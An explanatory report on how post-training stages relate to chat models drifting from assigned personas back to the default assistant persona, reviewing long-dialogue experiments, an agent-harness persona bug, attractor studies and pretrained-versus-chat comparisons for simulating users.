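# How post-training intensity affects the pull toward the default assistant persona

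## Pretraining, post-training and the default assistant character

A large language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. Developers turn it into a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude through a second phase of training, called post-training. After this phase, the model is by default polite, informative, eager to help and ready to mention that it is an AI. Users can tell the model to speak as a vampire, a Socratic tutor or a blunt critic instead, and at first it usually does. Over a long conversation, it often slides back to the helpful assistant. It is an open question how much of that slide comes from post-training, and from which part of it.

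*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case of a model returning to its assistant persona. Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google, was told to play the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, stay in character and never reveal that it was an AI, even if asked directly. When asked about hurting people with no prior conversation, the model answered in character, describing a pressure point that "can bring a giant to his knees". After 102 rounds of interview questions about favourite books, childhood memories and plans for the future, it flatly refused to answer the same question, and it responded to a question about crack cocaine with "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant."

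The second Lestat is probably better on safety grounds, but the concern here is whose voice it is. The vampire instruction still applied, and the conversation was well within the model's context window. The researchers also ran the same conversations with no persona assigned, and the persona replies grew more like those plain replies as the rounds went by. This report uses "reversion" to mean movement toward what the same model produces with no persona. The evidence comes from long dialogues with finished chat models, so it shows that reversion happens but not which stage of training caused it.

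### Many voices from one task

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the training time. The model learns a single task, predicting what comes next in trillions of words of web pages, books, code and forum threads. A model at this stage is called a pretrained or base model.

Predicting text well in pretraining requires some working model of the person speaking, and a language model acquires a great many of these over a huge body of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example. The pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a short story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the story, he writes her a lukewarm reference. A plausible continuation has to fit what Linda doesn't know and what David wants. Continuing a politician's speech or a quarrel on a forum likewise depends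 on what the speaker knows and wants.

A pretrained model can already write as a helpful assistant, among other characters. Marks and colleagues cite 2021 work in which researchers gave a pretrained model fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant, and the model continued in the same style. But a pretrained model doesn't yet favor the assistant over other characters, and if the text so far reads like a ghost story, it continues the ghost story.

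### What each stage of post-training does

Most companies keep how they train their models private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a full modern training sequence, with the data for every stage. The model's reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, is a convenient running example.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with example replies. Each update makes the example reply more probable, even when many other replies would have been acceptable, and there is no reward in the strict sense. After SFT, the model answers a question, whereas a pretrained model might have continued it with more questions. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think made two passes through about 2.27 million examples. A third were mathematics problems from one collection, and only 290 concerned the model's own identity. Any character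 the model picks up at this stage therefore presumably comes from how the other replies are written, though few of them are about character.

Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict which reply people prefer, then adjust the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Olmo 3 Think used DPO on 200,000 pairs, with a large model writing the preferred replies and a model about fifty times smaller writing the rejected ones. The improvement came from the contrast between the replies. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a development model only to imitate the preferred replies, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5,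 while training on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The model can also learn other differences between the preferred and rejected replies, such as tone.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own answers instead of example replies. The model writes several answers to a prompt, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In Olmo 3, a mathematics answer scored 1 if it matched the reference and 0 if it did not, and code had to pass tests. RLVR mainly makes the model more reliable on tasks of this kind. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a score for following checkable instructions rose from 75.9 to 88.2.

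About a fifth of Olmo 3's roughly 105,000 prompts at this last stage were general chat, which another language model graded for quality. That grade is the only reward in the mix that obviously bears on character. The team also limited each role-play character to ten appearances, after one, Natsuki, had appeared 1,284 times in an intermediate set of 57,819 chat samples. This removed a lot of role-play but left the range of characters largely unchanged.

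Commercial developers may add other training steps. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of how chat models represent characters internally, mentions training against a written specification of how the model should behave.

### The default persona and the assigned one

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares pretraining to assembling an enormous cast of characters and post-training to putting one of them centre stage. The default assistant persona is the character a post-trained model shows when nobody has assigned another. Researchers can measure a corresponding direction in the model's internal activity, which they call the Assistant Axis. A custom persona is any character, role or set of values that a prompt or earlier text assigns, such as Lestat or "answer as someone who puts family before career".

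The theatrical picture is probably incomplete. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that after models were trained on third-person stories about human characters, the assistant took on the characters' traits. Some of these traits were arbitrary, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger, and it seems unlikely that any coherent character in the pretraining text had them. Later training can apparently add new traits to the assistant as well as select among existing ones. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

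### Three things to measure

A study of "persona loss" may be measuring any of three properties. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes two of them, default collapse and steerability. Default collapse means that a model's replies concentrate on one perspective or manner when the prompt doesn't specify one. Steerability is how well the model adopts a different one when told to. Neither implies the other. For example, a cooking assistant may suggest dishes with animal products by default, but it should switch once it learns that the user is vegan. If it does, it is steerable, however narrow its default is.

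The third property is persistence, meaning how many turns the new persona lasts or how slowly it fades. The cooking assistant fails on persistence if it switches promptly but is using butter again by the thirtieth recipe. Gemma's Lestat failed in this way, because the persona was convincing at first but had disappeared by the end.

The distinction matters because most comparisons between training stages report either default collapse or steerability, which researchers can easily measure from single replies. Measuring persistence requires long conversations, and most studies that do this use finished chat models. A drop in steerability after a training stage makes a drop in persistence plausible, but researchers still need to measure persistence directly.

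The default assistant persona persists to some extent, but some long conversations pull models away from it. In Anthropic's simulated conversations with three finished chat models, therapy-style talk and philosophical questions about AI caused the models to drift steadily from the persona.

### What "intensity" can mean

"Heavier post-training" can mean an increase in any of at least five quantities, which don't have to rise together.

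The crudest measure of post-training intensity is the number of stages. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed several Olmo 3 models through their stages, sampling sixteen separate replies to each prompt and measuring how much they differed in meaning. Loss of this diversity is related to default collapse, but the study did not test personas. Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without writing out its reasoning, both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and ended with 38% and 34% of the pretrained model's diversity, respectively. Almost all of Think's loss occurred during SFT, while part of Instruct's occurred during DPO. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT, and this extra round of training, on more varied data, increased diversity, recovering a median of 40% of what had been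 lost.

Training steps are a better gauge, but only within a single run. The Olmo 3 team continued one reinforcement learning run from 750 steps to 2,300, and the later model can fairly be called more heavily trained. *WildTrace* (2026) repeated the Olmo 3 stages on the 7-billion-parameter model, using a learning rate eighty times higher for SFT than for DPO or reinforcement learning. The learning rate scales each adjustment to the model, so the same number of steps in different stages does not mean the same amount of training.

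Another aspect of intensity is the reward gap, the difference in reward between the favoured reply and its rivals. Dierking and colleagues weakened the signal in some runs by flipping the preference label on up to 45% of the training questions. A large gap need not concern character, though. Olmo 3's preference pairs were chosen for a wide gap in reasoning quality, and RLVR gives right answers the maximum reward and wrong ones the minimum, but neither gap directly indicates whether a model playing a vampire should sound like one.

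Some training methods apply a KL penalty when the model's replies become too unlike those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The penalty's weight is written β, and here a larger β always means a stronger penalty (in Dierking and colleagues' notation, it means a weaker one). Ordinary SFT has no KL penalty. The Olmo 3 team also dropped it from their reinforcement learning so that the model could change more freely, and reported no instability as a result.

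Dropping the KL penalty removes a restraint, but the model may still stay close to the reference model, so the distance it moves has to be measured separately. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured it in *RL's Razor*. They trained a small chat model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, science questions and tool use, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning that had no explicit KL penalty. At equal gains on the new task, reinforcement learning had moved the model much less and had done less damage to its other abilities.

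Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains the model on replies it has just written, which were already fairly probable, whereas SFT can pull it toward text it would never have produced. In a toy image task, they built SFT labels that stayed as close as possible to the starting model, and this version forgot even less than reinforcement learning did, so the method alone was not decisive. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports more forgetting from SFT. Both papers study abilities that a model loses to new training, which leaves the question of whether holding a persona behaves like one of those abilities.

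A result from Karouzos and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, again with no KL penalty, kept 93% of their diversity on average. However, these models were not trained on the assistant examples from the SFT stage, so the comparison varies both the data and the method.

Dierking and colleagues use "post-training pressure" to mean how hard training pushes toward its target, whether through more steps, a larger reward gap or a weaker penalty. They warn that settings can be ranked by pressure within one training set-up, but that there is no common scale for comparing pressure across methods.

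### Three candidate explanations

The first explanation is that strong optimization with a weak KL penalty moves so much probability onto assistant-like replies that other characters become hard to elicit. The second is that the training replies come from so few sources, in such similar voices, that the model learns one manner whatever the training method. The third is that training conversations are so short that a long dialogue is out of distribution (unlike the training examples), and the model falls back on its default persona.

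These explanations could all be true at once, but they predict different things. If optimization causes the damage, a stronger penalty should help, and the damage should probably show in the first reply. If the data cause it, the same method should do different harm on different data, as Karouzos and colleagues found for diversity. If length causes it, a persona should start well and fail as the conversation gets longer than the training examples. Olmo 3's data make the length explanation at least credible. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces a breakdown of the data for the Instruct version, in which the multi-turn category has 10,000 preference pairs and no SFT examples, although other categories may well contain conversations of several turns.

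The length explanation fits Lestat's strong start most easily, but a persona weakened by optimization might also hold for one reply and fail by the hundredth. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest another possibility, which doesn't require post-training. The growing conversation may simply dilute the instruction at its start, leaving the model to follow habits from pretraining. If so, a pretrained model should also lose its assigned character over a long dialogue, although it would have no trained assistant persona to return to.

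## What happens to an assigned persona over a long conversation

The Lestat dialogue is one of 252 that Luz de Araujo and colleagues generated with seven chat models, all of which had finished post-training. Because the dialogues are long, they directly measure how well a persona persists. On average across models and characters, the assigned persona faded as the conversation went on.

### A hundred rounds in character

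The models were Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 in two sizes each, two Llama-Nemotron models from Nvidia, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played eight fictional characters, including the boastful hunter Gaston, the office manager Michael Scott and the computer HAL 9000. The persona was in the system message, a block of instructions that stays at the top of the conversation. Each model also had the same conversations without a persona, as a baseline.

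The user's side came from two fixed lists of 102 messages. GPT-4o wrote the first, an interview that would suit anyone, with questions such as "Where did you grow up?", "How do you handle failure?" and "Can you describe the room we are in?" The second came from PRISM, a collection of real people's chats with language models, and was mostly practical requests and factual questions, such as a shortbread recipe, a four-day trip to Lyon or the state bird of Wisconsin. Each list ran in two shuffled orders. The dialogues are longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large log of real ChatGPT use, so the early rounds reflect ordinary use better than the late ones.

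Holding a fresh hundred-round conversation before every test question would have been impractical, so the researchers saved each dialogue and truncated it at ten evenly spaced lengths, from no history to the full transcript. They then placed each version before the test questions. A model playing Gaston therefore answers the same question with no history, after eleven rounds, after twenty-two, and so on. The questions covered the character's life and expertise and the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The tests also included ordinary instructions and a mix of harmful requests and harmless ones that only sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python script.

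A separate judge model graded most of the answers and rated the replies inside the dialogues for knowledge of the character, style and staying in character. One of the researchers then graded 250 items by hand. The researcher and the judge model agreed almost perfectly about refusals, and their in-dialogue ratings were within one point out of five 94% of the time. They agreed barely more than chance on the quality of answers to ordinary instructions (a Cohen's kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the results for answer quality deserve less trust.

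| Measure | As interviews get longer | As task dialogues get longer |
|---|---|---|
| In-dialogue ratings of the character | Fall, significantly only in the final rounds | Fall significantly from round 7 and never recover |
| Big Five profile | Moves away from the character's and toward the baseline's | Same, and ends closer to the baseline's |
| Questions about the character | Answers get worse | Answers get worse, to a similar degree |
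| Ordinary instructions | Answers improve toward the baseline | Answers improve, then get worse, as the baseline's do |
| Refusing harmful requests | More often | More often, but less than after interviews |
| Refusing harmless requests | More often | Less often |

At the start of a conversation, the persona models followed ordinary instructions less well than the baseline and complied with harmful requests more often. Both gaps shrank as the models lost their personas, so a developer who tracked only helpfulness and safety would see the models improve and could miss this change.

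### Reversion or mere decline

As the rounds went by, the models' Big Five profiles moved away from the character's reference profile and toward the profiles the same models showed with no persona. A falling score alone wouldn't show the move toward the no-persona profile, because a model that lost track of a long conversation would also score worse as Gaston, and it might end up rambling or sounding like some third character. General deterioration would explain the move away from the character but gives no particular reason to expect the replies to become more like those the model gives with no persona.

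Persona and baseline replies may also come to look alike because both are getting worse. This happened on IFBench, a test with instructions that a program can check, such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions. After long task dialogues, persona and baseline scores converged because the baseline had become less accurate.

The researchers used a data-mining tool to find word combinations that distinguished persona replies from baseline replies when there was no conversation history. For Gemini as Gaston, the character's patterns included "Gaston" together with "fights", and the assistant's included "As", "an" and "AI". The researchers then counted how often these same patterns appeared later in the conversation. The character's patterns became rarer and the assistant's became more common. Because the assistant's patterns came from replies written before a long conversation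 could degrade the model's output, deterioration alone is unlikely to explain why they became more common.

The reversion was partial, though. Rerunning the tool on replies given after the full dialogues turned up 41% fewer distinguishing patterns than at the start.

Refusals of harmless requests don't fit the pattern of reversion well. After interviews, persona models refused more of these requests than they had at the start, and more than the baseline did. Some refusals were in character. Gemini as Juno MacGuff, a sarcastic teenager, wouldn't give Minnie Mouse's address because she was "not some Disney character's personal assistant", while the model without a persona answered Mickey's Toontown. Other refusals sounded like the assistant. With no conversation history, Gemma as the witch Mary Sibley gave advice on staging a massacre for a television show, but after 102 rounds it refused.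 A count of refusals includes both kinds, so it is a poor measure of reversion by itself.

The type of conversation also affects how a model behaves when it slips from its persona back into the assistant. Gemma, assigned the persona of the vampire Lestat, sounded like an assistant after both conversations, but it refused to say what kind of drug crack is after the interview and gave an encyclopedia-style explanation after the task dialogue.

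### Why tasks wear a persona down faster

Seven rounds is well within ordinary use, so the early loss in task dialogues matters more in practice than what happens at round 100. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a similar earlier finding of significant drift within eight rounds.

Longer replies alone don't explain why models lose the persona faster in task dialogues. The gap between the two kinds of dialogue remained when the scores were plotted against the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of rounds. Every dialogue also fitted inside its model's context window. The longest was about 110,000 tokens, in a model that accepts 262,000.

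Luz de Araujo and colleagues think that each task instruction pulls the model out of character, while an interview keeps it there. The conversation history probably matters too. Every interview answer gives the model another passage of Lestat to continue from, whereas a task dialogue accumulates recipes and itineraries that show little of him. *The Assistant Axis* reports results consistent with tasks pulling models toward the assistant, whose purpose is practical help. Models with no assigned character stayed within the assistant's range of internal activity throughout coding and writing conversations.

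However, part of the gap may come from the measurement. A model playing a vampire has less opportunity to show its persona when asked about shortbread than when asked about its childhood, so in-dialogue ratings could be lower even if the persona were equally strong. Asking the same test questions after both kinds of dialogue gives a fairer comparison, and those results are mixed. Big Five profiles ended up closer to the baseline after task dialogues, but answers to questions about the character declined by similar amounts after both kinds.

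The task list also contains some messages that encourage the model to break character, such as "Who made you?" and "What data can you access?". But they are only a few of the 102 messages, so they can't easily explain a decline averaged across models, characters and two orderings. Tasks probably speed up reversion, but by less than the in-dialogue ratings suggest.

### When the persona instruction disappears

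The persona instruction stayed in place throughout all of these dialogues. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) looked at what happens when the instruction is gone but the conversation remains.

The study began with a chance observation in February 2026. A user sent an ordinary greeting to Paul, a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The agent responded as if Paul were somebody else and denied that it could send messages on Discord, the chat service on which the user was reading its reply.

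At intervals, the software around Paul sent it a "heartbeat", an automatic message that prompted it to check for anything it needed to do. With the persona in the system prompt on every turn, none of 46 tests, including a word-for-word replay of the incident, produced a failure. This ruled out Fraile Navarro's first explanation, that a long run of heartbeats had worn the persona away.

The fault was in the harness, the software that assembles the model's input. It added the persona to the system prompt when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed. In one logged session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 between the first turn and the second, while all 21 messages of conversation history stayed. The model could still read what it had said as Paul, but the system prompt no longer included the instruction to be Paul.

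Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault deliberately. The persona instruction appeared only on the first turn in 40 sessions and on every turn in another 20. Each session received between 1 and 15 heartbeats, followed by the greeting from the original incident. In 37 of the 40 first-turn-only sessions, the model treated Paul as another party, failed to recognise the chat channel or answered with the code meant for heartbeats. None of these failures occurred in the other 20 sessions. All ten first-turn-only sessions with a single heartbeat failed, and adding more heartbeats did not raise the failure rate.

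The agent sometimes kept the persona after losing the instruction. When a conversation with a person, rich in details of Paul, came just before the first turn without the instruction, the agent did not treat Paul as somebody else in any of 20 sessions. It is hard to know whether the human contact or the detail made the difference, because a heartbeat is automated and also says almost nothing about Paul. Restoring the instruction in time for the greeting prevented the failure in all 20 sessions where this happened. In five further conversations, the agent had been speaking of Paul in the third person, and restoring the instruction made it speak as Paul again.

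The reversion could also go unnoticed in ordinary conversation. In ten sessions, Fraile Navarro left Paul's name out of the greeting and the agents replied normally, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked directly who they were. Of 18 confused agents that resumed ordinary conversation after the user contradicted them ("I'm reading you on Discord, mate"), only one then identified itself as Paul, compared with all 17 in sessions that had kept the instruction. Those counts use a coding scheme that Fraile Navarro refined after graders disagreed, but the original scheme gave similar counts of 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.

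Fraile Navarro describes this as the difference between a represented identity and an enacted one. A persona is represented if information about it is available to the model, and enacted if "I" refers to it. Of the 18 recovered agents, 13 identified themselves as Claude and did not accept Paul as their identity. Four others said they were Claude but mentioned Paul as a role or label, for example as the bot's name. An agent that still had the instruction said it was Paul, with Opus 4.5 "under the hood". That reply contains nearly the same facts as "I'm Claude, and Paul is the bot's name", but its "I" refers to Paul instead of Claude.

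The stability of the sessions that kept the instruction does not necessarily contradict the Lestat result. Those sessions were much shorter, with at most 15 heartbeats in the main experiment, and the tests measured identity rather than manner. An agent could keep calling itself Paul even as its style and opinions became those of the default assistant, and the question "who am I talking to right now?" would not detect the change. Style ratings, in turn, could miss an agent that chats like Paul but believes it is Claude.

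The study covers one model in one harness. Fraile Navarro interprets the return to "I'm Claude" as a return to the identity that training instilled. That is plausible, but some of the pull toward Claude may have come from the text left in the system prompt. Those 27,478 characters were the harness's instructions, and most of the experiments ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

### Is the default persona an attractor?

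Fraile Navarro also connects the result to a "default-assistant attractor". In the study of dynamical systems, which change over time according to some rule, an attractor is a state that a system reaches from many starting points and returns to after a disturbance. For example, a marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom and rolls back there after a nudge. The set of starting points that lead to an attractor is called its basin.

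If the default persona were an attractor in this sense, we should expect any custom persona to revert to it eventually. The claim therefore needs evidence for both halves of the definition, and the second half is easy to get wrong.

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, shows why, in an experiment that didn't involve personas. GPT-4o-mini, a chat model, received its own output as input for 30 steps, with some text from outside the loop inserted along the way. Up to about 67% of the disturbed runs ended in a different state from a paired undisturbed run. But about 35% of pairs of undisturbed runs also ended in different states, purely because the model picks its words with some randomness.

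Much of the movement was also temporary. When the loop kept only the most recent 12,000 characters, at most about 36% of runs left their original state and were still outside it at the end. When the loop kept everything and the insertions were longer, the figure reached 75–80%. A disturbance that remains in the text can keep affecting the output, which complicates any test on a chatbot, because a conversation normally keeps its whole history.

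In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractors in debates between finished chat models. Two copies of the same model argued opposite sides of a topic such as school uniforms or the death penalty for 20 turns. The researchers converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that reflects its content and style, subtracted the average for the topic, and compared the results for the final replies.

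When copies of the same model debated each other, debates from different models started close together and then moved apart, each toward a region typical of its model. The same broad pattern appeared when the copies had no side to defend, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places. The regions correspond to recognisable habits. Claude Haiku, for example, commented on the conversation itself far more often than the other models did.

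The main score for how separate these regions are is less informative than it looks. For a model A, it takes the average squared distance between A's final replies and those of its nearest rival B, and divides by the spread of A's own final replies. Ko and Geiping treat a value above 1 as a sign of separation, and all eight models they scored pass, with values from 1.50 to 4.08. But the average squared distance between two groups always breaks down in the same way:

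average squared distance = spread of A + spread of B + squared distance between their centres

Dividing by the spread of A therefore always gives at least 1. An alternative score in the paper's appendix has no such minimum because it measures the rival's distance from A's centre. Four of the eight models (Nemotron, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus) score below 1 on this measure, which means the rival's final replies were closer to the model's centre than the model's own final replies typically were.

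The final replies of five models were also more spread out across topics than their first replies, whereas a system that is settling down would normally show less spread. Ko and Geiping describe broad regions rather than points. The evidence supports the claim that each model has characteristic habits late in a conversation, but it is weaker evidence that the model settles into them.

Debates between different models come closer to a disturbance test. On average, the two models' final replies were 24% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Claude Haiku moved least toward its partners and GPT-4.1 nano moved most. But the partner stayed until the end, so these debates can't show whether a model would have returned to its usual region after the partner left.

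The nearest equivalent to a persona in the study was the side each model had to defend, since it didn't assign characters either. GPT, Gemini and Qwen models tended to soften toward neutral whichever side they defended, which resembles reversion to the default. Grok stayed strongly supportive, but it also leaned that way when it had no side to defend, so it may only have been expressing its default.

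For the default assistant persona specifically, the first half of the definition has reasonable support. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested eight very different characters in seven models, and on average the replies moved toward the baseline. The replies had not fully reached it after 102 rounds, and nobody knows whether they would have with more rounds.

The second half has only scattered support. Paul's return to Claude after the instruction vanished looks like recovery from a disturbance, though a persona-rich conversation could delay it. *ContextEcho* (2026) provides evidence against spontaneous recovery. It reports that in long coding sessions, models that had drifted out of the assistant's manner largely regained it after the researchers inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens, so the return required intervention. A proper test would briefly move a model away from its default persona,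 remove the cause, and compare it with an undisturbed copy over many more turns. Until someone runs that test, "attractor" is a reasonable metaphor for the default persona, but it remains unproven as a literal description.

### No pretrained model for comparison

Every model in these experiments had already been through post-training. *Back in Style* (2026), a pilot study in which chat models imitated customers with assigned personas, reports that it could not determine whether training models to be helpful assistants limits how faithful a persona can be, because all its models had that training. The same limitation applies to Lestat and Paul.

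Differences between chat models don't settle whether post-training intensity affects how well a model keeps an assigned persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models kept their personas better. The loss of in-dialogue fidelity was about 14 points smaller on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 22) with each step up in size, from the smaller model in a family to the larger one and then to Gemini. But models of different sizes can also differ in their training, which the researchers did not vary separately.

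To attribute reversion to post-training, researchers would have to run the same long dialogues on a pretrained model, or on the same model at successive stages of training.

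## How pretrained models hold a persona compared with their chat versions

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have followed one assigned persona turn by turn in both a pretrained model and its chat version. The closest evidence comes from research on simulated users, where a language model plays the human side of a conversation so that developers can test chatbots cheaply. Playing a customer or a Reddit commenter is a persona task, and researchers have compared how both kinds of model perform it. Most of these tests use a single reply, so they are better evidence about steerability than about persistence.

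### A mixture of speakers

A pretrained model can write as many different characters. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, express this idea as a formula:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here c is the conversation so far, u is a possible next message, and z is a possible state of the speaker, including their feelings, beliefs and goals. The probability of a message is the average probability that a possible speaker would write it, with each speaker weighted by how likely they are given the conversation so far.

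Suppose a forum post could come from only two people, a teenager (70% likely) or a parent (30%). The teenager would write "lol" next with probability 0.2, and the parent with probability 0.01. Weighting these by how likely each writer is gives "lol" a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.143. If the post then mentions collecting the kids from school, the split might shift to 5% teenager and 95% parent, which lowers the probability of "lol" to about 0.02. Kang and colleagues call this narrowing "binding" the model to a persona. A long life story or a few samples of someone's own messages can do it.

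The formula describes human conversation, but a good enough model trained on representative human writing should come close to the same mixture, because pretraining pushes a model's probabilities toward the frequencies in its training text.

A short description constrains a model only loosely. "A 35-year-old nurse from Leeds" fits many people, so two runs may give her different hobbies, and Kang and colleagues don't count that as an error. For her to keep the same hobby, it has to stay in the text.

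They argue that post-training breaks this link between the text and the speaker. They suggest that in a chat model, the speaker's goals still depend on the conversation but the personality largely doesn't. This is too strong if taken literally, since Gemma's Lestat was convincing at first. A milder version is that post-training biases the model toward the assistant from the start, and the text of a custom persona has to overcome that bias.

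A head start for the assistant wouldn't by itself make a persona fade, though. Each in-character answer should be further evidence for Lestat and make him steadier as the interview goes on, yet Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw personas fade in interviews too. Something that grows with the conversation must be weakening the persona. One candidate is the model's own slips, because every assistant-like sentence in the text is further evidence for the assistant.

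### Matched pairs, one reply at a time

Kang and colleagues compared seven pretrained models with their chat versions. The models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had 7 to 24 billion parameters. Each model received a real conversation up to a person's turn and wrote eight versions of that person's next message. The conversations came from Reddit, from two logs of people using chatbots (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat) and from two collections of task conversations (MultiWOZ and DialOp). In MultiWOZ, people ask about restaurants and attractions in Cambridge, and in DialOp they plan a day out.

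The main score, MAUVE, runs from 0 to 1. It converts each message into a list of numbers, groups similar messages together and compares how often human and model messages fall into each group. A model loses points both for writing things that people rarely write and for leaving out things that they often write, so it can't score well by repeating one human-sounding sentence. The table gives the scores for the three largest pairs, with the pretrained model before the chat version.

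| Collection | Mistral Small 24B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.97, 0.90 | 0.97, 0.77 | 0.96, 0.78 |
| WildChat | 0.97, 0.62 | 0.97, 0.50 | 0.97, 0.87 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.95, 0.70 | 0.95, 0.60 | 0.95, 0.83 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.71, 0.75 | 0.71, 0.51 |
| DialOp | 0.59, 0.49 | 0.56, 0.40 | 0.64, 0.08 |

On Reddit and the chatbot logs, the pretrained models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, while the chat versions scored between 0.50 and 0.90. The drop varied by model and dataset. Among the chat versions, Mistral's did best on Reddit but lost much more than Qwen3's on WildChat.

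The pretrained models also did much worse on the two task collections, and on MultiWOZ the chat version of Qwen2.5 scored slightly higher than the pretrained version. The prompt there gives the speaker a goal, and pursuing a goal from a prompt is close to what chat models are trained to do. Scores are safer to compare within a row than between rows, because MAUVE is sensitive to sample size and DialOp had only 306 test points, while Reddit had 1,024.

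Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. On Reddit, the pretrained Qwen2.5 14B had a perplexity of 12.9 on people's real messages and 16.5 on its own. The chat version had a perplexity of 32.2 on real messages and 2.8 on its own, so it had concentrated its probability on a narrow range of messages that people seldom write. The gap was much smaller for Mistral's chat version, which had a perplexity of 13.4 on real messages and 10.4 on its own.

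A simulated customer should also do what real customers do, in a plausible order. Kang and colleagues labelled the MultiWOZ turns by function, such as informing, requesting or thanking, and compared the models' sequences with the human ones. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For sequences of three turns, the divergence rose from 0.330 in Mistral's pretrained version to 0.346 in its chat version, and from 0.331 to 0.389 for Qwen3 14B, whose chat version is a reasoning model. For Qwen2.5 14B it fell from 0.325 to 0.321, and on single turns the chat version was clearly closer to people than the pretrained version was (0.119 against 0.175).

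Most of these gaps are small, and the program that labelled the models' turns matched the human annotations exactly on only 88.6% of real turns. The chat version of Qwen3 8B also beat its pretrained version on single turns, so Qwen2.5 is not the only exception. Overall, the dialogue-act results favour pretrained models only weakly.

The clearest difference in behaviour comes from DialOp, where each traveller has a private list of preferences. One conversation opens with the other party asking, "Hi, how are you doing today?" The real person and a pretrained model both replied that they were fine. A chat model replied that it was in town for the day and wanted recommendations, ideally for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

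On average, chat models stated 2.8 to 6.6 of their assigned preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for pretrained models. Kang and colleagues put the difference at three to seven times. Some of this difference is an artefact of the counting, because preferences are easier to spot when chat models copy the wording of the preference list than when pretrained models paraphrase it.

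The Lestat persona disappeared, whereas these chat models overplay the assigned persona from the first message. But this overplaying resembles the assistant's habit of answering every part of a request as fully as it can.

### One model writes and the other chooses

Kang and colleagues also combined the two kinds of model in what they call a tandem, where a pretrained model writes several candidate messages and a chat model chooses one. The chat model has to copy its choice word for word, so it can reject a message that makes no sense but can't rewrite one in its own style. In one version, the chat model first plans what the speaker believes and wants, and in another it takes the first candidate that meets a list of criteria.

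When the pretrained Mistral wrote and Qwen3 14B chose, the three-turn divergence on MultiWOZ fell to 0.280, lower than for any single model. The MAUVE score rose to 0.87, compared with 0.67 for the pretrained Mistral alone. But when the pretrained Qwen3 14B did the writing, the method lowered its MAUVE score on MultiWOZ from 0.71 to 0.40.

In a control, the chat version of Qwen3 14B chose among candidate messages it had written itself. It scored 0.81 on LMSYS-Chat and 0.73 on Reddit, compared with 0.96 and 0.92 when it chose among candidates from its pretrained version. The same model chose each time, so the difference came from the candidates. Post-training seems to have changed what the model writes more than its ability to recognise a plausible human message. The same might be true of fictional characters, but the tandem experiments covered only ordinary people, one message at a time.

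### Training both versions to play the user

Another way to compare pretrained and chat models is to train both for the same role and see what remains of the assistant. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flipping the Dialogue* with Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They used ordinary SFT on about 344,000 WildChat conversations to train each model to write the user's messages instead of the chatbot's. Each model received a one-sentence summary of what the user wanted and also learned to end the conversation where the user had.

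| Measure, 8-billion-parameter model | Pretrained start | Chat start | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, according to an AI detector | 80% | 57% | 90% |
| Variety of wording in opening messages | 95% | 89% | 94% |
| Overlap with the words of the summary | 3% | 9% | 2% |
| Ending at the right point (F1 score, out of 100) | 64 | 57 | not measured |
| Staying in the user's role | 94% | 95% | not measured |
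| Sticking to the user's original aim | 95% | 98% | not measured |

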